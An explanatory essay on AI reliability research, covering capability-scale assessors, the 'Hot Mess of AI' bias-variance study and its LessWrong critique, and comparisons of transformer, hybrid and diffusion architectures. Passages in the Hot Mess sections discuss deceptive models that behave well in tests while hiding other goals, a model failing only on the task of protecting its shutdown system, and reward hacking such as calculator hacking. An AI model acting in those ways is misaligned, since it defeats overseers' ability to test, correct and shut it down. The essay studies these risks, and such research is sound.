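A time horizon describes each task by one number, the time it takes a person. Zhou and colleagues base their assessors on 18 scales, which describe each task much more fully. Each scale runs from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Besides reasoning and knowledge, the scales cover features such as how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. The researchers also estimate each model's ability on the same scales.

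In their simplified example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The prediction is that the model will fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. An average score could not support this kind of prediction, and neither could the time a task takes people. A task might take people hours because it needs a rare piece of knowledge or because it has a hundred easy steps, and one of these may be far easier for a model than the other.

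The method beat assessors trained directly on the text of the questions, with the biggest advantage on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. But on new benchmarks, it predicted o1's failures less well than GPT-4o's. The study doesn't show whether that decline has continued in stronger models, because the best models of late 2026 are several generations beyond o1.

Unlike a scaling curve, the method predicts an existing model's success on new questions, and developers must train an assessor on each new model's results. To forecast the success of a model that nobody has built, they would first have to extrapolate its abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on model size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved most in models trained to reason at length. A forecaster who knows how large the next model will be might therefore extrapolate its scores on the knowledge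 scales with some confidence, but its scores on the reasoning scales depend on training methods that may not have been invented yet.

High reliability also makes an assessor harder to train, because the assessor learns from the model's failures. In the study, o1 answered 84% of the 16,108 questions correctly, which left about 2,600 failures to learn from. A model that answered 99.9% correctly would leave about 16, spread over 18 scales. Researchers would need far more questions or much harder ones. But a pattern learned from failures on very hard questions might not explain why the model occasionally gets an easy one wrong.

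## Can errors in today's models tell us how superhuman AI would fail?

How an AI system fails can matter as much as how often it fails. A very capable system that consistently pursued an unintended goal could do far more harm than one that made scattered mistakes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured whether current models' errors are mostly consistent or scattered. It found that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer, and suggested that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The finding about long reasoning holds up well on the tasks tested. The suggestion about advanced AI has much less support, because model size had mixed effects on consistency and the measure doesn't account for how dangerous an error is.

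### Splitting error into bias and variance

To separate consistent errors from inconsistent ones, researchers run a model on the same question many times. Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. Variance is how widely the individual results scatter around their own average. Together they make up the total error:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if the average result is right but individual runs miss in different directions.

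If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), which add up to its failure rate, 1 − p. The steady customer-service agent from earlier never succeeds on refunds, so its errors are all bias and its error-incoherence is 0%. The erratic agent succeeds 80% of the time on every request, so its squared bias is 0.04, its variance is 0.16 and its error-incoherence is 80%. For pass-or-fail tasks, error-incoherence is the chance that, after a randomly chosen failure, the agent would succeed if it tried again.

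Hägele and colleagues used this version for programming tasks. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version based on the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives each option, and one based on squared differences gave similar results.

Error-incoherence can rise even when a model becomes less erratic, as an invented example shows.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
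| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 60% |

The larger model has less bias and less variance. Its error-incoherence is higher only because bias fell more than variance did, by 87% compared with 40%. Higher accuracy can also raise error-incoherence. If the erratic agent's accuracy improved to 95% on every request, its error-incoherence would rise from 80% to 95%, although it would fail only a quarter as often.

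### What the experiments found

The researchers tested three leading reasoning models of mid-2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 programming problems from real software projects (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about the model's attitudes, such as whether it would mind being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different groups of example questions in the prompt and ran each group three times, so the variance on these two sets includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

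On every kind of task, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or agents took more actions. Length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. On the science questions, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, even though the larger ones got more answers right.

The effect of size depended on the task and the model family.

| Setting | Error-incoherence as models grew |
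|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy general-knowledge questions | Fell |
| Qwen3, hardest general-knowledge questions | Rose, but noisily |
| Gemma3, hardest general-knowledge questions | Rose slightly |
| Llama3, hardest general-knowledge questions | Did not rise |
| Toy optimizer, 47,000 to 5 million parameters | Rose |

In Qwen3, squared bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

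Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the fall in error-incoherence on easy questions, because they make right answers look like consistent errors. Suppose 2% of the answers in the key are wrong and a model fails at random on 10% of its attempts at the other questions. Its error-incoherence is about 75%, using the pass-or-fail formula. If its random failures drop to 1%, its error-incoherence falls to 33%, even though all its real errors are still random.

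The toy optimizer experiment was a more controlled test of whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue it steadily. The researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each model then took 2,048 steps using its own predictions. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. However, the researchers had turned off random sampling, so the variance reflects different starting points, not repeated runs of the same task. In addition, the small models had low variance partly because they got stuck.

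RobertM, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, made a broader objection to this test in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM argued that the small models were biased because they couldn't reach the minimum, and that the danger the paper is about only resembles cases where a model could reach the minimum but heads somewhere else.

RobertM also argued that the abstract emphasised the wrong results, since error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most experiments. For Gemma3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the balance of evidence depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He counted the toy optimizer and a survey of people's opinions as clear cases of more capable systems being less coherent. Neither is good evidence about large language models, so the comparisons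 within model families deserve the most weight. Their results are mixed.

### Do long answers only reflect hard questions?

Models reason for longer on harder questions and get more of them wrong. A reader on LessWrong therefore called the main finding trivial, seeing no reason to expect a consistent wrong goal to become more common as well. But mistakes can become more common without becoming less consistent. A model can give the same wrong answer to a hard question every time, as people often do with trick questions.

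Hägele and colleagues also split each model's answers to each science question at the median reasoning length, and its runs of each programming task at the median number of actions. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Question difficulty can't explain that gap, because both halves contain the same questions. Accuracy can't explain it either, because equally accurate systems can differ widely in error-incoherence, as the two customer-service agents do.

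The comparison still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may write more because it is undecided between two options, and then pick one almost at random. The questions could also produce the pattern. If a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options but a long one can support all four, longer answers will vary more regardless of the model.

To test for a causal effect, researchers would need to vary the length of reasoning directly. The closest experiment raised the models' reasoning budgets, the settings that control how much they reason. This slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore seems to be a useful warning sign that another attempt might give a different answer, but telling a model to reason less would probably not make it more consistent.

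### What repeated sampling can fix

Averaging several answers reduces variance because independent deviations partly cancel. With E answers, variance falls to 1/E of its original size and bias stays the same. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging the probabilities it gave to each option across groups of up to 32 answers.

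For the larger model in the invented example, averaging would have these effects:

| Answers averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.055 | 27% |
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 4% |

The first four answers remove almost half of the error, while the next 28 remove less than a quarter of what remains. The error cannot fall below 0.04, however many answers are added.

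A majority vote can even lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote among thousands of tries will almost always pick the wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting reduced small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it examined. Neither the level of agreement between answers nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens reliably identified the problems where voting would help.

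On some tasks, a model's errors are nearly all bias, with almost no variance to remove. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), researchers had models stand in for individual voters. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and using five runs instead of one did not detectably change the error for the worst-represented group.

A newer result seems to conflict with the Hot Mess findings. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and compared their wrong answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Agreement between runs is therefore a less reliable sign that an answer is right.

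The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half. Its wrong answers always match, yet its error-incoherence is 50%, because a second try is often right when the first was wrong. Althoubi also compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning. But Althoubi's result does rule out the claim that more reasoning always makes mistakes more scattered.

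Repeated sampling also requires a task that can be repeated safely. An agent that has sent a payment or deleted a database can't average that action with other attempts, although it could compare several plans before acting.

### Why the pattern might continue

Hägele and colleagues did not test what causes error-incoherence, but they give two reasons to expect it in more capable systems. One is that variance builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. This resembles LeCun's argument about compounding errors, except that it allows for correction. The other is that a language model is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next, and developers have to train it to steer towards an outcome. As models gain abilities, the range of possible states and actions grows, which the researchers expect to make consistent steering harder.

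They support the second reason with the mathematical claim that systems that optimise a fixed goal have "measure zero" among all possible dynamical systems, meaning that a system picked at random would almost never be one. RobertM's critique includes a reply, written by Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English. Models still write grammatical English, because developers don't pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed with the reply and said his point was that developers have to work for nearly every property they want. If so, the argument can't show whether developers will find it harder to make a model pursue a goal consistently than to give it the right goal.

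RobertM adds that developers are working hard on this property because they want agents that can finish long tasks. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such work reduces total error without targeting the split between bias and variance. His point about incentives is fair, but the future split remains unknown. Developers benefit from reducing variance on long tasks, and METR's measurements show that agents can now complete much longer tasks than before.

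Sohl-Dickstein defends the extrapolation mainly on the grounds that scaling laws for training loss have often held from toy systems up to capable models. He trusts measured trends more than thought experiments about superintelligence. But error-incoherence is a ratio of errors on particular tasks, and those errors are harder to predict than loss. A small amount of bias that scaling doesn't remove can also reverse the trend in error-incoherence.

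Suppose the larger model in the invented example keeps growing, and each tenfold increase in scale halves its variance and cuts its squared bias to a third. In a second version, 0.01 of the original 0.04 in squared bias comes from a flaw in the training goal, and scaling reduces only the other 0.03.

| Tenfold increases in scale | Error-incoherence if all bias shrinks | Error-incoherence if 0.01 remains |
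|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 60% |
| 3 | 84% | 40% |
| 6 | 94% | 9% |

The two versions start out identical and end with opposite kinds of failure. Hägele and colleagues similarly worry that where training goals are poorly specified, the resulting bias would come to dominate as other errors disappear, though they believe the goals in their own tasks were well specified. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training reward instead of doing what the developers wanted. The prediction of inconsistent failures applies only to systems trained towards the right goal.

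### What the ratio leaves out

RobertM asks readers to imagine a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence would be almost 100%, but he sees no reason to conclude that it wouldn't pursue goals contrary to people's interests. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better situation, because any unwanted goal would vary between runs and over time.

That is reassuring only if no small group of errors causes most of the harm. For example, a model might fail at random once in 1,000 attempts on ordinary tasks but always do the wrong thing on one task in a million. Its error-incoherence would be 99.8%. If the exceptional task is to protect the system that lets people shut the model down, the most important failure barely affects the average.

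The two also disagree about deceptive models, which would behave well during tests to pursue other goals later. Sohl-Dickstein says their failures would count as bias, because they would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome. That is true if the test includes situations where the model misbehaves. If it doesn't, as RobertM fears, the measured error will include only the model's ordinary mistakes, not its deception.

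A third objection is that varied behaviour can be a sign of skill. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, and a writer may want a different draft each time. This objection matters little for the paper's multiple-choice and programming tests, which have defined targets, but it would matter for open-ended work. The researchers acknowledge that they can measure bias only where there is a clear target.

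David Johnston, another participant in the discussion, gave a partial defence. If an AI system becomes highly competent before it acquires the right goal, its failures should be consistent, because it will be able to achieve what it pursues and will rarely benefit from acting at random. Mostly inconsistent failures would then be some evidence against that scenario. Johnston thought the direction of the evidence was fairly clear but called it "extremely weak". This argument is better than the one about dynamical systems because it explains why the two kinds of risk should produce different patterns of error, but it still depends on testing systems competent enough to pursue a wrong goal effectively.

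Even a truly incoherent system could be dangerous. The paper's idea comes from a 2023 blog post by Sohl-Dickstein, which reported a survey of 15 people. Some of them listed AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations, and separate groups ranked the 60 entries by intelligence and by coherence. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But a commenter on RobertM's post noted that Google is far more powerful now than when it had fewer than ten employees, even though it is probably less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to the 2023 post, proposes asking how much influence a system has on the world instead of how coherent it is.

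Other definitions of coherence also give different trends. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models made thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes, and researchers tested how well a single scale of preferences explained those choices. The fit improved steadily with model size. A larger model could therefore have more orderly preferences while a greater share of its remaining errors varied from run to run.

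### What the authors changed

One of the paper's authors replied to RobertM that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The author added that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein later wrote that the accompanying blog post had been hasty and that parts of it were "sloppy". He took the blame for this but maintained that RobertM was wrong about the paper itself.

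The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues uses "error incoherence" and makes narrower claims.

| Original blog post | Revised blog post |
|---|---|
| "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
| "Variance dominates on complex tasks" | "Errors are variance dominated on long tasks" |
| The results "are evidence" about future failures | The results "are a piece of evidence" |

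The revised paper clarifies that the results concern the make-up of errors, and it adds a paragraph on the method's limits. It goes further than the blog post because it still concludes that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't correspond to any stable goal.

### How far the results extend

There is good evidence that, on tasks with clear right answers, reasoning models from mid-2025 make less consistent errors when they reason for longer. This pattern appeared in models from several developers, on very different tasks, and within repeated runs of the same question. It is reasonable to expect the same of somewhat newer models trained in similar ways, although the size of the effect could change and its cause is unknown.

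The results on size support a weaker conclusion, that scaling up a model doesn't reliably make its remaining errors more consistent. The evidence from language models of known size comes from three families. The largest Qwen3 model in the study had 32 billion parameters, and Moonshot's K3 has almost 90 times as many in total. Princeton's finding that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones adds little support, because Princeton measured the consistency of all outcomes, including successes.

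The experiments provide only a slight reason to expect superhuman AI to fail inconsistently rather than consistently. None of the tested models was capable enough to show what a highly competent system with a wrong goal would do, and the tests were not designed to detect a system that hides such a goal. Developers can use the results to justify extra checks on long tasks, where a second attempt may expose a mistake, but not to justify weakening safeguards against a system that makes the same harmful choice every time.

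## What evidence would justify a change of architecture?

The strongest justification for replacing the transformer would come from training transformers and models of another architecture on the same data, with the same method and amount of computation, and finding the other architecture clearly more reliable at several sizes. Evidence that today's models are unreliable is not enough. Researchers have begun to train models for such comparisons, but they have mostly compared accuracy. Other architectures are worth testing for reliability, but there is little reason to abandon the transformer until someone has done so.

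### From a trend to a new design

An argument that starts from the trend Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 and ends with a new architecture depends on five claims.

| Claim | What would test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The trend is real | New questions with checked answers, each run several times | The trend disappears when researchers remove flawed questions |
| It holds across independent families | Models from developers with different data and methods | It appears only in families that share data or methods |
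| The architecture causes it | Models that differ only in architecture | Retraining the same network removes the errors |
| It will persist at the scale that matters | A prediction published before anyone tests the larger model | The prediction does no better than a guess of "no change" |
| An available alternative does better at acceptable cost | Reliability at equal computation | The alternative fails elsewhere, or costs more than the errors it prevents |

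If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 33%.

Developers don't need the whole argument, however, if they can establish the last claim directly. If a new architecture is more reliable at the same cost, they should use it, even if transformers are improving and post-training caused most of the errors of 2024. The other four claims matter when someone wants developers to switch before anyone has shown that an alternative is better.

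### Is the trend real?

Fodor argues in *Line Goes Up?* (2025) that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well models do related work, because public questions end up in training data and developers tune their models to the tests. For example, GPT-4 got 65% of one set of published physics questions right but only 26% of freshly generated ones.

Fodor disputes the belief that models are rapidly becoming more capable, but the same argument weakens the finding that reliability lags behind accuracy. If leaked questions inflate newer models' accuracy, part of the gap between the two trends comes from overstated accuracy rather than stagnant reliability. Fodor also notes that models did about as well on the hardest questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as on the easier ones, so people's ratings of difficulty may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. That is a problem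 for users, who rely on their own sense of difficulty, but it doesn't mean that models are getting worse at anything.

Researchers can answer the objection about leaked questions by writing new ones. They also need to account for responses that aren't independent. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses from only 350 prompts. Because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike, the sample was equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses, and the margins of error should have been about 2.3 times as wide. The main results kept the same direction after this correction.

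### Why 32 models are a small sample

The same problem affects models. The 2024 study covered 32 of them, but they came from three families, and models in a family resemble one another. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations such a sample is worth with the formula

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the average number of models per family, and ρ is the correlation between models in the same family. This correlation is 0 if they are no more alike than models from different families and 1 if they are all the same. The table uses ρ = 0.8 as an illustration.

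| Models | Families | Worth this many independent models |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (the 2024 study) | 3 | 3.7 |
| 320 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 32 | 16 | 17.8 |
| 15 (Princeton's agent study) | 3 | 3.6 |

Testing ten times as many models from the same three families would add almost no evidence, while spreading 32 models over 16 families would add a lot. The true correlation between models in the same family is unknown and probably differs between measures. If it were 0.2, the 2024 study's models would provide about as much evidence as 11 independent ones.

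Three families are too few to rule out coincidence. If each family were equally likely to get better or worse, all three would get worse 12.5% of the time. It takes five families to bring that below 5%. Standard statistical tests also give too many false alarms with so few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, reports that tests meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time with 11 to 20 models. It gives the usual minimum as about 50 groups.

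Model families from different developers aren't fully independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It lists overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible reasons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more often their errors matched, even across developers.

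Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of how much models agree can change drastically with the assumed baseline and the choice of models and questions. The errors are clearly related, but this sensitivity makes it hard to tell how much of the relationship comes from shared methods and how much from the questions.

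If models in different families had even a modest correlation of 0.3, the 2024 study's 32 models would be worth about 2.1 independent ones, and an unlimited number of families would be worth only 3.3. This second adjustment is necessary for anyone concluding that transformers are unreliable however developers train them, because nearly every model in the sample had similar training. Someone studying only how language models behave when developers train them in the usual way can ignore it, since the shared methods are part of what they are studying.

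The effects of size and release date are also hard to separate, because newer models tend to be larger. If the two correlated at 0.9 across a sample, estimating the effect of size equally precisely would take about five times as many models as if they were uncorrelated. A few old, large models or new, small ones would therefore be more useful than many that follow the usual pattern.

### Better experiments

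When models are similar, researchers can learn little about models in general from a few families, but they can compare models within a family more precisely. If two models differ only in architecture, whatever they share cancels out in the comparison. With a correlation of 0.8, the difference between two such models has a fifth of the variance of the difference between two unrelated ones, so one matched pair provides about as much information as five unmatched pairs. For the same reason, the nine pairs of base and post-trained models were the best evidence in the 2024 study.

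*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) shows how much care a fair comparison of architectures takes. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens each. Models of the same size had the same depth and width and learned from the same collection of text. Allen-Zhu also tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, separately for every design. Otherwise, a new design can win because its inventor tuned it more carefully than the old one.

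Small experiments can miss real differences. In earlier runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, most differences between carefully tuned architectures disappeared. Some became measurable only with ten times as much text, and others were easier to see in models with under 100 million parameters that Allen-Zhu trained on artificial puzzles. Finding no difference on standard tests is therefore weak evidence that two architectures are equally good, at least at the sizes most university researchers can afford.

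Each run with 8 billion parameters cost about $100,000, so ten matched pairs would cost about $2 million. That is a lot for a university but little for a leading developer. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would take about 100 times the computation, or roughly $10 million per run at the same rates.

Researchers should compare the two architectures at several model sizes, because an advantage can shrink as models grow. If a new architecture makes 20% fewer errors at 1 billion parameters, 10% fewer at 3 billion and 5% fewer at 8 billion, it will probably make little difference in a much larger model. Researchers should also give each architecture at least two kinds of post-training. If one kind raises the number of wrong answers in both architectures and the other lowers it in both, post-training affects errors more than the choice of architecture does.

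### Predictions made in advance

Researchers who already know the results can usually find a curve that fits them. To test whether a trend will persist, researchers need to publish a prediction before anyone has trained the larger model.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to do this with commercial models. Researchers publish their hypothesis and method, specify which future models will qualify, and run the study on the first qualifying model that a developer releases. They can't adjust their prompts to suit a model that doesn't exist yet. The team tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. About 73% of the setups that produced a false result on one model didn't produce it on the next. In a further, preregistered test, six of seven false results disappeared.

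OpenAI researchers have tried to forecast rates of misbehaviour in a similar way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had new models continue conversations that users had begun with older ones, and used the results to forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur in real use. They finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the actual rates.

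In 11 of the 20 categories, the forecasts were closer than a guess that nothing would change, but overall they were no better than that guess. They did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and were closer in 8 of those 11 categories. The worst error was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, which the team expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses but found in 35.2, about 21 times as often. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and real use, which better engineering might fix.

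Williams and colleagues could test the finished model. Predicting the failures of a model that nobody has trained yet is harder, so anyone who expects an architecture's problems to persist should at least predict them more accurately than by guessing that the next model will be like the last. A good test would be to train transformers and an alternative architecture at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, publish the predicted error rates of both at 30 billion, and then train both at that size.

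### Recurrent and hybrid networks

A transformer can access every earlier token in its input. A recurrent network instead compresses earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts but loses details. State-space models such as Mamba work this way, and hybrids combine recurrent layers with attention.

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compared models with 8 billion parameters trained on the same text. The Mamba models matched or beat transformers on many tasks but did worse when they had to copy something from the prompt, such as a number from a phone book. Allen-Zhu found the same weakness in newer recurrent designs. Some matched or beat transformers on standard tests but couldn't reliably recall a person's year of birth from a few short statements mixed with 500 tokens of unrelated text. These alternatives to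 the transformer had a problem very similar to the one that worried Zhou and colleagues, where a high score hides failures on an easy task.

Hybrids look more promising. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid as similar as possible to Olmo 3, an existing open transformer. Both models were trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, and the hybrid needed 49% fewer tokens to reach the same score on a general-knowledge test.

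The closest thing to a reliability result is RULER, which tests how well models use information from long texts.

| Model | Score at 4,000 tokens | Score at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (transformer) | 95.8 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, with the same method of extending its range | 92.8 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, with a different method | 92.2 | 85.0 |

The hybrid was slightly worse on short texts but better on long ones. At 64,000 tokens, changing how the model's context window was extended added 8.1 points, while changing the architecture added 6.0.

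The main results don't cover calibration, avoidance, hallucination or consistency between runs. Other researchers could measure these without training a model, because both models are available to download. Merrill and colleagues also gave the hybrid the same kind of post-training as Olmo 3, so someone could ask both models the 2024 study's questions before and after post-training. This would directly test whether the change of architecture affects how often models give wrong answers instead of declining to answer.

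In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) used the pair to see where the two designs differ. The hybrid was better on average, and also at predicting nouns, verbs and other words that carry content and at remembering which person had which attribute. The transformer was better at closing brackets opened earlier in the text, and the two were about equal on long repeated phrases. Switching to the hybrid would therefore make some errors more common.

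*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compared hallucination in transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids on 20 tasks. It found that neither transformers nor the alternatives hallucinated more overall, but they differed greatly on particular tasks. FalconMamba, a recurrent model, answered 0.7% of questions about obscure facts correctly, while Falcon, a similar transformer, answered 17.5% correctly. On Memo Trap, the task with altered sayings, FalconMamba scored 58.8 and Falcon 38.9. The study did not match the models' training data, so architecture may not be the only reason for these gaps.

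### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. In principle, this lets them plan a whole answer instead of committing to it one word at a time. That should help if LeCun is right that errors build up in models that generate text from left to right.

Guo and Tan (2026) tested this in *Lost in Diffusion* with two pairs of base models. LLaDA-8B resembles LLaMA-3-8B in structure and size. Dream-7B's developers made it by retraining a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to work by diffusion, so the two started with the same knowledge.

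| Model | Type | Wrong, as a share of factual questions attempted | Accepted a made-up thing as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Left to right | 85.9% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 95.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Left to right | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 92.5% | 98.5% |

The diffusion models did worse on both measures in both pairs. One likely reason is that they couldn't change a word once they had filled it in, so an early mistake still spoiled the rest. They also failed in new ways, such as suddenly switching to an unrelated topic. Guo and Tan acknowledge that retraining changes what a model knows, and that the models had not learned to fill in blocks of text as long as those in the test. The study didn't test newer diffusion models, which can revise their words.

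Results for models that describe images are more mixed. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) compares two models that share training data. Of the objects that the diffusion model Dimple mentioned, 19.6% weren't in the picture, compared with 14.5% for the left-to-right model LLaVA-Next. When the researchers made Dimple write from left to right, without changing its weights, its rate fell to 16.2%, which closed about two-thirds of the gap. But the lowest rate, 11.7%, came from another diffusion model, Dream-VL, which was trained differently from the others. The method of writing therefore can't be the only thing that affects the rate.

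These studies provide little evidence about architecture in the strict sense, because a diffusion model can use a transformer, as LLaDA does. Diffusion and autoregressive models differ mainly in their training task and the order in which they generate text. The most tightly controlled comparison, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), gave both types the same data and computation, but its models had at most 163 million parameters and it judged the quality of their text only informally.

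### Designs that nobody has compared fairly

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how reliable transformers and world models are at equal computation, using a world model such as the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture that LeCun favours. Such a comparison would be hard to design because a world model needs another component to turn its predictions into answers, and researchers would have to match that component as well.

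The same gap in the evidence exists for the hybrids of neural networks and explicit rules that Marcus recommends. Successes such as AlphaFold show that the approach can work on a well-defined problem, but not that it would make a general assistant more reliable. A fair test is easier here because researchers can run the same agent with and without its rule-based parts, giving both versions the same amount of computing power.

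The same test should apply to formal checkers, which are programs that accept a proof or a piece of software only if it meets a precise specification. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem on each try, and tries are independent. With three tries and a perfect checker, it would return a correct answer to 94% of problems and no answer to the other 6%. A majority vote over the same three tries would be right only 65% of the time and would give the user wrong answers to many of the rest.

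The real gain would be smaller, because models often fail the same problem every time. A checker also can't detect when a specification doesn't match what the user wanted. If 5% of specifications are wrong, some accepted answers will be wrong too, even though they appear guaranteed to be correct. Nobody can write a specification for most everyday requests, but where someone can, a checker removes most wrong answers.

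### The case for precaution

In aviation, developers have to show that a system is safe before anyone uses it. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), members of the same team told the US government that agents working alone in critical infrastructure will probably need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and that no current agent comes close.

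On this view, waiting for proof that the architecture is at fault is dangerous. Companies are already giving agents more responsibility, and as more hospitals, banks and power networks depend on one design, a shared flaw could do more harm and the design would take longer to replace. Developing an alternative takes years, so developers who start only when the evidence is conclusive will finish too late.

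This is a strong argument for restricting what current models do without supervision, but a much weaker one for changing the architecture, because a new architecture would have to meet the same standard. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below one in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system. A million copies could accumulate that many hours in four months, but they would all share the same flaws. No new design could pass such a test soon, and an unfamiliar one would start with a shorter track record than the transformer.

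The gap is also far larger than any known difference between architectures. Raising the success rate from 80% to 99.9% requires cutting failures by a factor of 200. In the diffusion comparisons and the Olmo results, the better design never cut errors by as much as half.

Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining systems that fail independently. Two systems that each fail once in 32,000 hours would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if 1% of one system's failures also affected the other, joint failures would be more than 300 times as common. Since models from different companies often make the same mistakes, a second model may be a poor backup for the first.

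The best precautionary argument for developing other architectures is that a second design could serve as a check even if it were no more reliable than a transformer, provided it failed on different tasks. The contrast between FalconMamba and Falcon suggests this is possible. Kim and colleagues also found, on a leaderboard of 349 models, that two models with the same base architecture gave matching wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than two with different architectures, after allowing for other similarities. But accurate models with different architectures still shared many errors, so researchers would have to measure the overlap before relying on a second design as a check.

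### The case against switching

The transformer works well enough that more than one industry has built its tools around it, and engineers know many of its weaknesses. A replacement would have unfamiliar weaknesses, as the diffusion models did. Merrill and colleagues, who favour hybrids, write that there is no consensus on whether the benefits justify the cost and risk of switching.

New training methods may remove a flaw in current models before a new architecture is ready. For example, reasoning models do not show self-conditioning, which had looked like a flaw in the architecture. In self-conditioning, a model's earlier mistakes lead it to make more.

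But switching is easier than it may seem, because developers can keep some of a transformer's attention layers and replace the others. Alibaba and Moonshot have already released hybrids of this kind, and the efficiency gains give other companies a reason to follow. Those companies may adopt the new designs for cheaper training and higher scores without checking whether the models have become more or less dependable.

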